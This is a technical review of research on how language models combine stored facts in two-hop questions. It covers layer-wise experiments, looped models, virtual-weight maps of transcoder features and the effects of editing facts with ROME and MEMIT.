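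Balesni and colleagues also tried storing the facts in the order the model would need them, training the first facts into roughly the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers and the second facts into the next 12. Two-hop performance stayed close to chance, so storing the second fact in later layers isn't enough. They suspect that the first fact produces the bridge entity in a form the second fact can't use. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to output Hay, while learning Hay's birthplace teaches it to start from the written name "Hay", and the internal state that produces a name may not work as a substitute for reading it.

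### Which of the two facts must the model have practised?

Wang and colleagues drew both facts in their hardest questions from the set-aside group, so they couldn't tell which one caused the failure. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) separated the questions by which fact came from that group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the questions the same way in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* and studied what each layer does.

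Zhang and colleagues also used an eight-layer model. Its training data included 38,000 "practised" facts, which appeared both alone and inside two-hop questions, and 2,000 "isolated" facts, which appeared only alone. The four test sets cover every combination of practised and isolated facts in the first and second hops.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% |
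| isolated | practised | over 80% |
| practised | isolated | almost 0% |
| isolated | isolated | almost 0% |

Later in training, the model learns to use an isolated fact as the first hop, but it can't use one as the second hop.

Ye and colleagues had tested the same point more precisely. They let certain facts appear in two-hop training questions as first hops but never as second hops. The model then answered questions that needed those facts first, but failed on new questions that needed them second. A fact therefore has to appear as a second hop in training before the model can use it as one in new questions. The more often a fact had appeared as a second hop, the earlier in training the model answered new questions that relied on it.

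### A chain that works and a chain that fails

Suppose a model trained on invented facts has learned five single facts. Mira and Oren both work for Tolvane, and Tolvane is in the city of Brask. Pell works for Dunmar, and Dunmar is in the city of Veld. The training data also includes one two-hop question, "Oren, employer, city", with the answer Brask.

Given "Mira, employer, city", the lower layers represent Tolvane at the position of "employer" by layer 5. In layers 6 to 8, attention carries this state to "city". Those layers had to learn that Tolvane and "city" give Brask to answer the question about Oren. The model outputs "Brask", although its training data contained no two-hop questions about Mira.

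Given "Pell, employer, city", the first half works equally well, and the state at "employer" represents Dunmar. But training never required layers 6 to 8 to retrieve Dunmar's city. When the model learned that fact, the input was "Dunmar, city", and the lower layers had already retrieved Veld by layer 5, so the upper layers only had to turn Veld into an output. When they receive Dunmar instead, they can't retrieve its city. The model still gives Pell's employer and Dunmar's city correctly when asked for each separately.

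Ye and colleagues explain why the first hop is easier. As with Mozart's mother in the previous section, the model does the same computation at "employer" whether or not "city" follows, so training on the single fact about Mira also trains the first hop of any longer question about her.

### Testing the account layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues first used the logit lens to find where the bridge entity appears. It was clearly readable at the first relation by layer 5, and the final answer began to emerge at the second relation after that layer.

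They then tested whether the model represents an entity the same way regardless of which facts led to it. In the invented example, they would take the layer-5 state for Tolvane from "Mira, employer" and put it into the question about Oren. If the two states are interchangeable, the answer should still be Brask. Early in training, such swaps usually made the answer wrong. Swaps between practised facts began to work as the model learned to combine those facts in new ways. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later, when the model learned to use them as first hops. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model did depend on the information in that state.

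This result is more informative than a readable bridge entity. In Ye and colleagues' model, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity for practised facts 92% of the time while the model was still only memorising. Later, it recovered 81% of the bridge entities from isolated facts when the model couldn't yet use them. A state can contain a readable "Tolvane" but be too different from the states the upper layers have learned to use for them to use it.

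To check what the upper layers do, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the model's last hidden state from its layer-5 state with a single linear map. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts, as expected if layer 5 already contains the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. They were much less accurate for two-hop questions.

They also blocked attention in three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking the relation's access to the entity reduced accuracy greatly in the lower layers but only slightly in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, blocking the second relation's access to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy nearly to zero in layers 6 to 8. So the upper layers use information from other positions only when the question has a second hop.

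The strongest evidence comes from an attempt to fix the failure. The researchers fed layer-5 states for an entity and a relation directly into layer 6 and trained the upper layers to give the answer, using only the isolated facts. In the example, those layers would learn that the states for Dunmar and "city" together give Veld. Accuracy rose substantially on both test sets where the model had been failing, even though it still saw no two-hop question containing those facts.

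### Reusing the same layers

A looped model can use one stored copy of a fact for both hops, because the second pass through the layers uses the same weights as the first. Wang and colleagues had already found that a model whose upper four layers shared weights with the lower four slowly learned to combine set-aside facts.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a four-layer block. The model never learned to combine the isolated facts when the block ran once. It learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data when the block ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two runs of the block, stayed at zero accuracy on these combinations, so depth alone doesn't explain the improvement.

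Zhang and colleagues' looped model raised accuracy from almost zero to 97% when the first fact was practised and the second was isolated. When both facts were isolated, accuracy was 84% in the main comparison but about 60% in an appendix, which doesn't explain the difference. Sharing weights also raised the cosine similarity between the bridge entity's state at layer 5 and the state its written name produces at layer 1, from about zero in the ordinary model to 0.81.

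Looping doesn't guarantee this match. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *DiscoLoop*, using two separate groups of 500 entities. The model learned single facts about both groups but saw two-hop questions about only one. With two passes through its layers, it correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that group and 8.3% about the other.

The bridge entity was not missing in either case. After the first pass, the logit lens gave it a probability of essentially 1. But the state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's embedding, the vector that the model looks up when it reads the name. The researchers therefore mixed the two between passes:

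new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding of the most likely entity

Accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and accuracy on both groups was close to 100% with α around 0.5. The researchers didn't retrain the model, so it must already have had the facts and a working way to combine them. This is good evidence for the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected, and it could also explain why putting facts in the right layers of Llama didn't help.

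The 8.3% result looks worse than the other looped results, but the training data also differed. Fu and colleagues used two two-hop questions per practised fact, while Zhang and colleagues used 7.2. Training with fewer questions put less pressure on Fu and colleagues' model to make bridge entities usable, which may account for part of the gap.

### When stored facts become available

Massoli and colleagues measured how far a model has to run before a single fact can be read from it. They trained looped models on invented biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people. After each pass, they fitted a small decoder to predict attributes such as a person's birth city, and scored it in bits:

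readable bits = log₂(number of possible values) − decoder's average loss

With 200 possible cities, a decoder scores 7.64 bits if it is always certain of the right city and 6.64 bits if it always gives the right city a probability of one half. The table shows how many passes the models needed to reach 95% of their final score.

| People in training data | Model with 4 passes | Model with 8 passes |
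|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

The final scores were almost identical, so the models with more to store had learned each fact about equally well, but the facts became readable at later layers. In ordinary models with the same number of parameters, they became readable later still. With 100,000 people, these models reached half their final score only 92% of the way through their layers. If a bridge entity became readable that late, almost no layers would remain for a second lookup.

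The delay depends on the training method. When the researchers trained the model to give the right answer after every pass, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first pass. Ordinary language models usually learn only from their final output, so training doesn't directly reward having a fact ready early.

For longer chains, Massoli and colleagues used the looped models that Kohli and colleagues had released. As the previous section described, changing a bridge entity in one of these models redirected its final answer. After one more pass through the four layers, the next two entities in the chain had changed to match the new entity in 81% to 98% of cases. The third had changed in 31% to 71% of cases, and the fourth was essentially unaffected.

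This agrees with how quickly the models solve chains. The model that always used six passes in training reached 80% accuracy on 6-hop chains after four passes and on 12-hop chains after six. A second model, which used between two and eight passes in training, needed two and five passes respectively, but it had also trained on longer chains. When Massoli and colleagues trained new models of both kinds on chains of up to 13 hops, most of this advantage disappeared.

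Extra passes at test time help up to a point. Kohli and colleagues' model with eight training passes learned chains of up to 16 hops and could solve 24-hop chains when allowed more passes. With too many passes, the models' confidence in the right answer fell, a problem known as overthinking. Massoli and colleagues found the same limit in models trained with six passes, which on average could solve 15-hop chains after seven passes but only 14-hop chains after nine or ten.

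Even invented facts can allow shortcuts. In an early version of Kohli and colleagues' experiment, models trained on at most 40 hops seemed to solve 80-hop chains. But when the researchers replaced hidden states one at a time on a 60-hop chain, only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In a random set of facts, several entities can share the same employer or city, so different chains tend to merge, and eventually the last few relations almost determine the end point. When the researchers rebuilt the data so that no two entities had the same target for any relation, the apparent 80-hop ability disappeared. All the long-chain results above come from the rebuilt version.

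### What this implies for ordinary language models

A model can know a fact when the question names its subject and still be unable to use that fact when it has to work out the subject first. It can probably still recall that Austin is the capital of Texas after working out the state, because many texts ask for or mention a state's capital without naming the state. A fact that appears in training text only with its subject named, such as the founder of an obscure company, may be available only in the early layers.

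This makes the usual control in two-hop tests weaker than it seems. Detkov and colleagues counted a chain only if the model could answer each hop separately, but a model that can do so may still be unable to access the second fact at the depth where it needs it. An attribution graph could therefore correctly show an active bridge entity with no useful edge to the answer, in which case the fault would lie in the model rather than the transcoder.

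Some evidence from pretrained models supports this. Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed in the same case as the small models, when the second fact had never been used as a second hop during training. *Hopping Too Late* corrected many wrong answers by taking a bridge entity that had appeared in late layers and supplying it to early ones. Neither result shows how often a pretrained model stores a fact in only some of its layers.

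Several features of the small models limit the comparison. Their questions have no grammar, and most use one token per entity. When Wang and colleagues tried two-token names, the model learned to combine facts more slowly but in the same way. Ye and colleagues found a consistent pattern with three hops, where every fact after the first had to be a practised one. They still call their findings preliminary guidance for large models, whose knowledge is much richer and may interact differently.

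The proportion of two-hop examples is a bigger difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work found that models need more than about 5.4 two-hop examples per fact to learn to combine even practised facts, while one standard question set drawn from Wikipedia has about 0.5. To test their looped model on real facts, they selected an unusually dense part of Wikidata, centred on 100 well-connected people, and wrote about 16,000 facts and 110,700 two-hop questions in ordinary language. To discourage guessing, they also limited how often any answer could follow the same pair of relations.

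Two looped designs trained on this text correctly answered 74% and 79% of questions when the second fact was isolated, and 62% and 66% when both facts were. So looping can work with real names and sentences. But these were small models trained from scratch on selected data, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a non-looped model's score on the same questions. They do cite a 2025 study in which a non-looped model, trained on Wikipedia questions with extra facts added, learned new combinations of practised facts but failed when both facts were isolated.

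These results make it plausible that GPT-6 Astra's looped design contributes to its strong multi-hop scores, as Subramani suspects. Testing this would require comparing the model with a non-looped one trained on the same data, and only OpenAI could do that.

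## Evidence from weights and edited facts on how knowledge is organised

The Dallas graph shows that Texas features helped produce "Austin" on one prompt. It can't show whether the same features would help answer a question about the governor of Texas, or whether the model finds every capital by the same method. It also doesn't show where the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital, because an active feature is a sign that the model has recalled something but doesn't identify the weights that held it. To study these questions, researchers examine the feature-to-feature connections that stay the same on every prompt. They also change a fact in the weights and look at what else changes.

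### Connections that hold on every prompt

The fixed part of the connection between two features is the virtual weight. For a source feature s and a later target feature t, it is

V(s→t) = (Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)) · e_t

As before, d_s(ℓ) and e_t are decoder and encoder vectors, and the sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads. Multiplying V by s's activation on a prompt gives the part of the edge that travels through the residual stream at one token position.

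A table of all the virtual weights would be an unreliable map of the model's knowledge because many of its entries would be meaningless. The model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' vectors have to overlap. A feature for sourdough bread could therefore have a large virtual weight to "say Austin" even if no text ever activates both. Researchers call such connections interference. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of it when they listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, since many of the connected features had no clear link to games.

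Graphs of single prompts largely avoid this problem, because inactive features have zero activation and so contribute nothing. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives this as the main reason for studying such graphs.

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

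TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[z_s z_t] / E[z_t]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. E is the average over a large sample of text, and z_s and z_t are the source and target activations. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation there. These invented numbers show how this fraction changes the ranking of connections to "say Austin".

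| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activation with "say Austin" | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourdough bread | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Formal English | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

The sourdough connection disappears, as it should. In the real example, TWERA removed many unrelated features from the list for "say a game name" and kept relevant ones, such as one for ultimate frisbee.

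But the last row of the table shows a distortion. A feature active in almost all English prose ranks above Texas, although its virtual weight is only a fifth as large. Ameisen and colleagues found many real cases in which a tiny virtual weight had a large TWERA. The ranking also depends on the text sample, a weakness that Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Insights*.

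Suppression causes the opposite error. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so TWERA is zero no matter how strong the connection is. The "known answer" features that keep Haiku from declining to answer a question could be missing from the map for this reason.

Neither measure includes attention. If Texas features are active at "Dallas" and "say Austin" features at "is", the connection between them runs through attention heads, and the virtual weight doesn't describe it. For two-hop questions, this omission may be a bigger problem than interference.

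### Measuring interference in a trained model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, showed that a trained language model contains interference. Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. It has about 331 million virtual weights when written out as connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs.

One of these weights connects the token "IN" to the output "utions". It is the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes a prediction worse whenever it affects one. Such a weight can remain after training because 4,096 possible outputs share 256 dimensions, so the model can't adjust each connection separately.

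The researchers measured each weight's effect on the output and, for a sample of weights, whether removing the weight raised or lowered the model's loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone is a poor guide. When connections were ranked by size, a Chinese-text feature had sensible top connections, but a feature for the ends of French words had Arabic characters at the top. Ranking by effect on the output worked better, and TWERA gave quite similar results.

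Filtering still didn't make the model readable. Removing the 85% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.07, but about 50 million weights remained, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better set of units would help more than a better filter.

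*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a trained ranking that separates interference from useful weights in Olah and colleagues' toy model, which has 16,384 virtual weights. A CLT with 30 million features, like Haiku's, has hundreds of trillions of feature pairs, so methods that test or train every weight won't carry over directly.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use virtual weights for the smaller task of describing individual features. They keep only connections that are much larger than the rest, then run the suggested tokens through the model to check that they activate the feature. Their descriptions were as good as or better than those of existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens. Checking the tokens is essential, given what Turner and colleagues found about large weights, but it also limits the method, because a feature for Texan law or government depends on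 context and may not respond to any single token.

### A readable map for addition, but not for facts

Addition is the clearest case in which virtual weights produced a readable map. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. That left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and most of the connections between them made sense. For example, features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 connect to features for outputting a number ending in 5, as do features for adding numbers ending in 7 and 8.

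Restricting the features to one subject removes most of the interference, because it excludes unrelated features such as those for bread or French law. But this map still describes the transcoder's features, which may break up a more regular structure in the model.

Ameisen and colleagues found most other connections across prompts hard to understand, and they have published no comparable map for facts. Facts have no complete table of inputs like the one for sums, but researchers could build a small one. Combining fifty states with twenty relations, such as capital, governor and largest city, would give 1,000 questions with a manageable set of active features. Researchers would still need to add the connections that pass through attention.

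Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built a broader map from a biology textbook. They selected features specific to biology, linked those that occurred in the same sentences or chapters, and used a transcoder to trace connections between two neighbouring layers. The resulting clusters matched the book's chapters and subchapters, which is partly expected because the selection favoured features concentrated in particular chapters. More importantly, the map groups features by topic, so a similar map would place features for Dallas and Austin close together whether the model linked them directly or through Texas.

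### Is there one Texas feature?

As described earlier, no single "say during" feature covered all twelve prompts. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one general feature. Haiku's group of Texas features looks like another example.

Training for sparsity encourages a transcoder to split general features into narrower ones. Suppose it has to represent 50 states, each discussed in connection with 20 topics. With general features it needs 70, and a sentence about Texan law activates two of them, "Texas" and "law". With one feature for each combination it needs 1,000, but the sentence activates only one. A small transcoder has no room for 1,000 features, but a large one does, and the sparsity penalty favours using them. This would explain why Ameisen and colleagues found that features became less general as the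 CLT grew.

Splitting can also leave general features that don't respond to some of the cases they would be expected to cover. Ameisen and colleagues mention features such as "US cities except New York and Los Angeles", where narrower features represent the most common cases instead. Similarly, a Texas feature could fail to respond to "Dallas" if the transcoder has another feature for Dallas as a Texan city.

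Comparing graphs can make the model's knowledge look more fragmented than it is. If one Texas feature is active in a question about the capital and a different one in a question about the governor, the model may still be using the same internal signal for both. One test would be to compare the vectors the two features write. If they point in nearly the same direction, later layers receive nearly the same signal. Another test would be to swap the two features and check whether both answers stay the same. The swaps in Haiku don't settle this, because the source prompts and the target prompt all asked for a capital.

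A smaller CLT reduces feature splitting but captures less of what the model computes. Other researchers have proposed dictionaries that hold both general and narrow features, which could avoid this trade-off.

### Is "capital of" one operation?

The name Texas doesn't imply Austin, so the model must store that pairing somewhere. But it could represent the request for a capital in the same way across states. The neuron that Arora and colleagues tested in Llama is good evidence for this, because changing it alone switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions.

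A different line of research asks how much of a relation a simple formula can capture. Work from 2023 by Hernandez and colleagues showed that, for many relations, a linear map can approximate everything the later layers do to get from a subject to the answer:

f(s) = W s + b

Here s is the model's vector for a subject such as France, and W and b are a matrix and a vector fitted to one relation. The model's output layer then turns f(s) into a word.

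*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) applied the map for each of 47 relations in GPT-J to the subjects of every other relation. Many maps worked on relations they weren't fitted to, in several cases with more than 70% accuracy, which would not be expected if each relation had its own operation. For instance, the maps from capital cities to countries and from foods to countries both seem to extract a general "country of" property. The maps also share so much structure that the researchers could compress all 47 from about 788 million numbers to under a million and still get better accuracy than with separately estimated maps.

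These maps are approximations and may be coarser than the model itself. On new subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps averaged 42% accuracy, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

A country's capital and its largest city are a harder pair to tell apart, because both answers are cities in the same country. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses 22 countries where the two differ and the model gets both right. It splits each map into the constant b, which it calls the anchor, and the part that depends on the country. The full map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries, while its anchor alone gave none. Combining that anchor with the country-dependent part of the map for largest cities also gave 12 correct capitals.

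So the anchor seems to carry the request for a capital, and the other part identifies the country. Anchors fitted to one set of countries worked about as well on others, as expected if the request is shared across countries. But the result doesn't show how the model combines the two parts to reach the answer. The vector for a country might already contain both its capital and its largest city, with the request only selecting between them. The model would then store many pairs and use one shared way of choosing among them, which fits the earlier account of single-fact recall.

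### Editing a fact and tracing the prompt again

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, look for the features behind a fact by changing the fact and comparing graphs from before and after. They edit the model with MEMIT, the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It builds on ROME, the single-layer method that Meng and colleagues used to move the Space Needle to Paris. Both methods treat the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. If k is the pattern of neuron activations for a subject and v* is the output that would produce the new answer, the simplest edit is

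ΔW = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

With this change, (W + ΔW)k equals v*, while any pattern at right angles to k gives the same output as before. The full method also accounts for typical patterns for other subjects, to disturb them less. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, here layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B.

Friedman and Song then trace the same prompt in both models with the same CLT. They sort nodes by whether each appeared or disappeared, and rank them by how much their influence on the answer changed. They measure influence on the old answer in the first graph and on the new answer in the second.

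Their main example is an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The features that disappeared included ones for the Louvre, the Grand Palais and even the French Revolution. The new ones included features for Italy, Roman legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes. These labels are fairly convincing because they come from text samples published with the CLT, not from descriptions written for this experiment. But one of the highest-ranked new features had no clear meaning and also appeared in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated subjects, so it probably reflects the act of editing rather than anything about Rome.

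### Which changes matter?

Most of the changes have little to do with the edited fact. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph counted as new, and 27.2% of those in the original graph had disappeared. Friedman and Song therefore calibrated the comparison with prompts about other subjects, whose answers the edit shouldn't affect. They kept only nodes whose change was larger than that of 99% of the nodes on those prompts. This left 14.0% of the nodes in the edited model's graph and 3.2% of those in the original graph.

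To check that the selected nodes matter, they changed them in the unedited model for 24 facts. They tried to raise the new answer by activating nodes that had appeared, and to suppress the old answer by reversing or removing nodes that had disappeared. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of nodes chosen only for their influence in the corresponding graph. The table gives the change in the answer's logit, relative to the vocabulary average, when they used the top 5% of nodes.

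| Test | Nodes from the comparison of graphs | Most influential nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise new answer, uncalibrated | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise new answer, calibrated | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppress old answer, uncalibrated | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppress old answer, calibrated | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was clearly better than the simple ranking at finding nodes that raise the new answer. For suppressing the old answer, it did about as well before calibration and worse after. Suppression is more relevant to how the model originally stored the fact, and on that test the edit added nothing to what researchers could get from the original graph. The figures are optimistic for both methods because the researchers used the strength and layer range that worked best for each set.

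The edit also makes the CLT less reliable. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts, so error nodes supplied more of the influence, but the score barely changed on prompts about other facts. The CLT learned its features from the original model, so it has no good match for some of what MEMIT wrote. Further training on the edited model's activations didn't restore the score, though that training stopped after only 100 steps. The second graph therefore doesn't show part of the new route to "Rome".

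### Where an edit goes is not where the fact was

In the Eiffel Tower example, many of the new nodes were in layers 7 to 10 at the end of the tower's name. MEMIT changed layers 3 to 10 at that position, so these nodes don't show that the model had stored the tower's location there. The nodes that disappeared are better evidence, since the method didn't determine their location. But most of them were in layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to output "Paris", so they probably depend on the stored fact without containing it.

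An edit can also succeed at many depths. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to write facts into layer 5, 10, 15 or 20 of GPT-J. At each layer, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 94% to 100% of the 100 facts tested. This agrees with the earlier finding from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that edits can work outside the location identified by causal tracing. An edit only has to add a signal strong enough to outweigh the old answer, and it can do that without changing the weights that produced that answer.

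### Do edits reach two-hop answers?

If a model stores each fact once and uses that copy everywhere, editing the fact should change every answer that depends on it. He et al. tested this with two-hop questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" For some questions they edited the first fact, making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building and France the right answer. For others they edited the second, placing the Burj Khalifa in Spain. The table compares accuracy on a rephrased question about the edited fact with accuracy on the two-hop question.

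| Layers edited | First fact edited: single | First fact edited: two-hop | Second fact edited: single | Second fact edited: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Most edits didn't carry over. GPT-J may also struggle with some of these questions before any edit, so the edits may not be the only cause of the low scores. The effect of depth is more informative. When the edited fact came second, moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 made the model much worse at recalling the fact by itself but better at using it in a two-hop question. Two-hop accuracy rose from about 5% to about 36% of single-fact accuracy. One would expect this if the model looks up the second fact only after its early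 layers have found the bridge entity, and it matches the results from models trained on invented facts.

Writing the same fact into six layers raised two-hop accuracy to 39.8% when the edited fact came second. Some of that gain is probably not two-hop reasoning, so it doesn't confirm that the model needs several copies of a fact. The six-layer edits also made the model give the edited answer where it didn't belong. Accuracy on the other, unedited fact was 50.1%, compared with 74.9% after a single edit at layer 5. For these questions the edited answer is also the final answer, so a model that outputs "Spain" too readily gets a higher score. When the edited fact came first, the same error would produce "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France", and there the six-layer edit did slightly worse than layer 5 alone.

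MEMIT has similar trouble. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about well-known subjects from RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts that should change along with an edited one. MEMIT scored 25.6% on questions that combined the edited fact with another fact about its new answer, and zero on questions that reached the edited subject through a different starting entity. Two newer methods scored 48% to 50% on the first kind and also zero on the second. The second test may be flawed, since all three methods scored exactly zero. The nonzero scores may partly reflect copying, because *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the benchmark's test questions have an answer that appears word for word in the edit.

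Newer methods do somewhat better on longer chains. The method in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) achieved relative gains over the best earlier method of 6.3% on two-hop questions and 15.8% on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B. The measure used requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. The method also takes the other changed facts in each chain into account when it makes an edit, so the result provides little evidence about whether a single edit spreads unaided.

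An edit may fail on two-hop questions because the model keeps another copy of the fact for use as a second hop, which the edit left unchanged. Alternatively, the model may have only one copy, and the edit may work for the written name "Burj Khalifa" but not for the internal state that the model produces after identifying the tallest building. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by feeding that internal state from a two-hop question into the edited layer. If the layer then produced "Spain", the edit would work for the bridge entity, and the failure would come from the model identifying that entity too late for the edited layer to use it.
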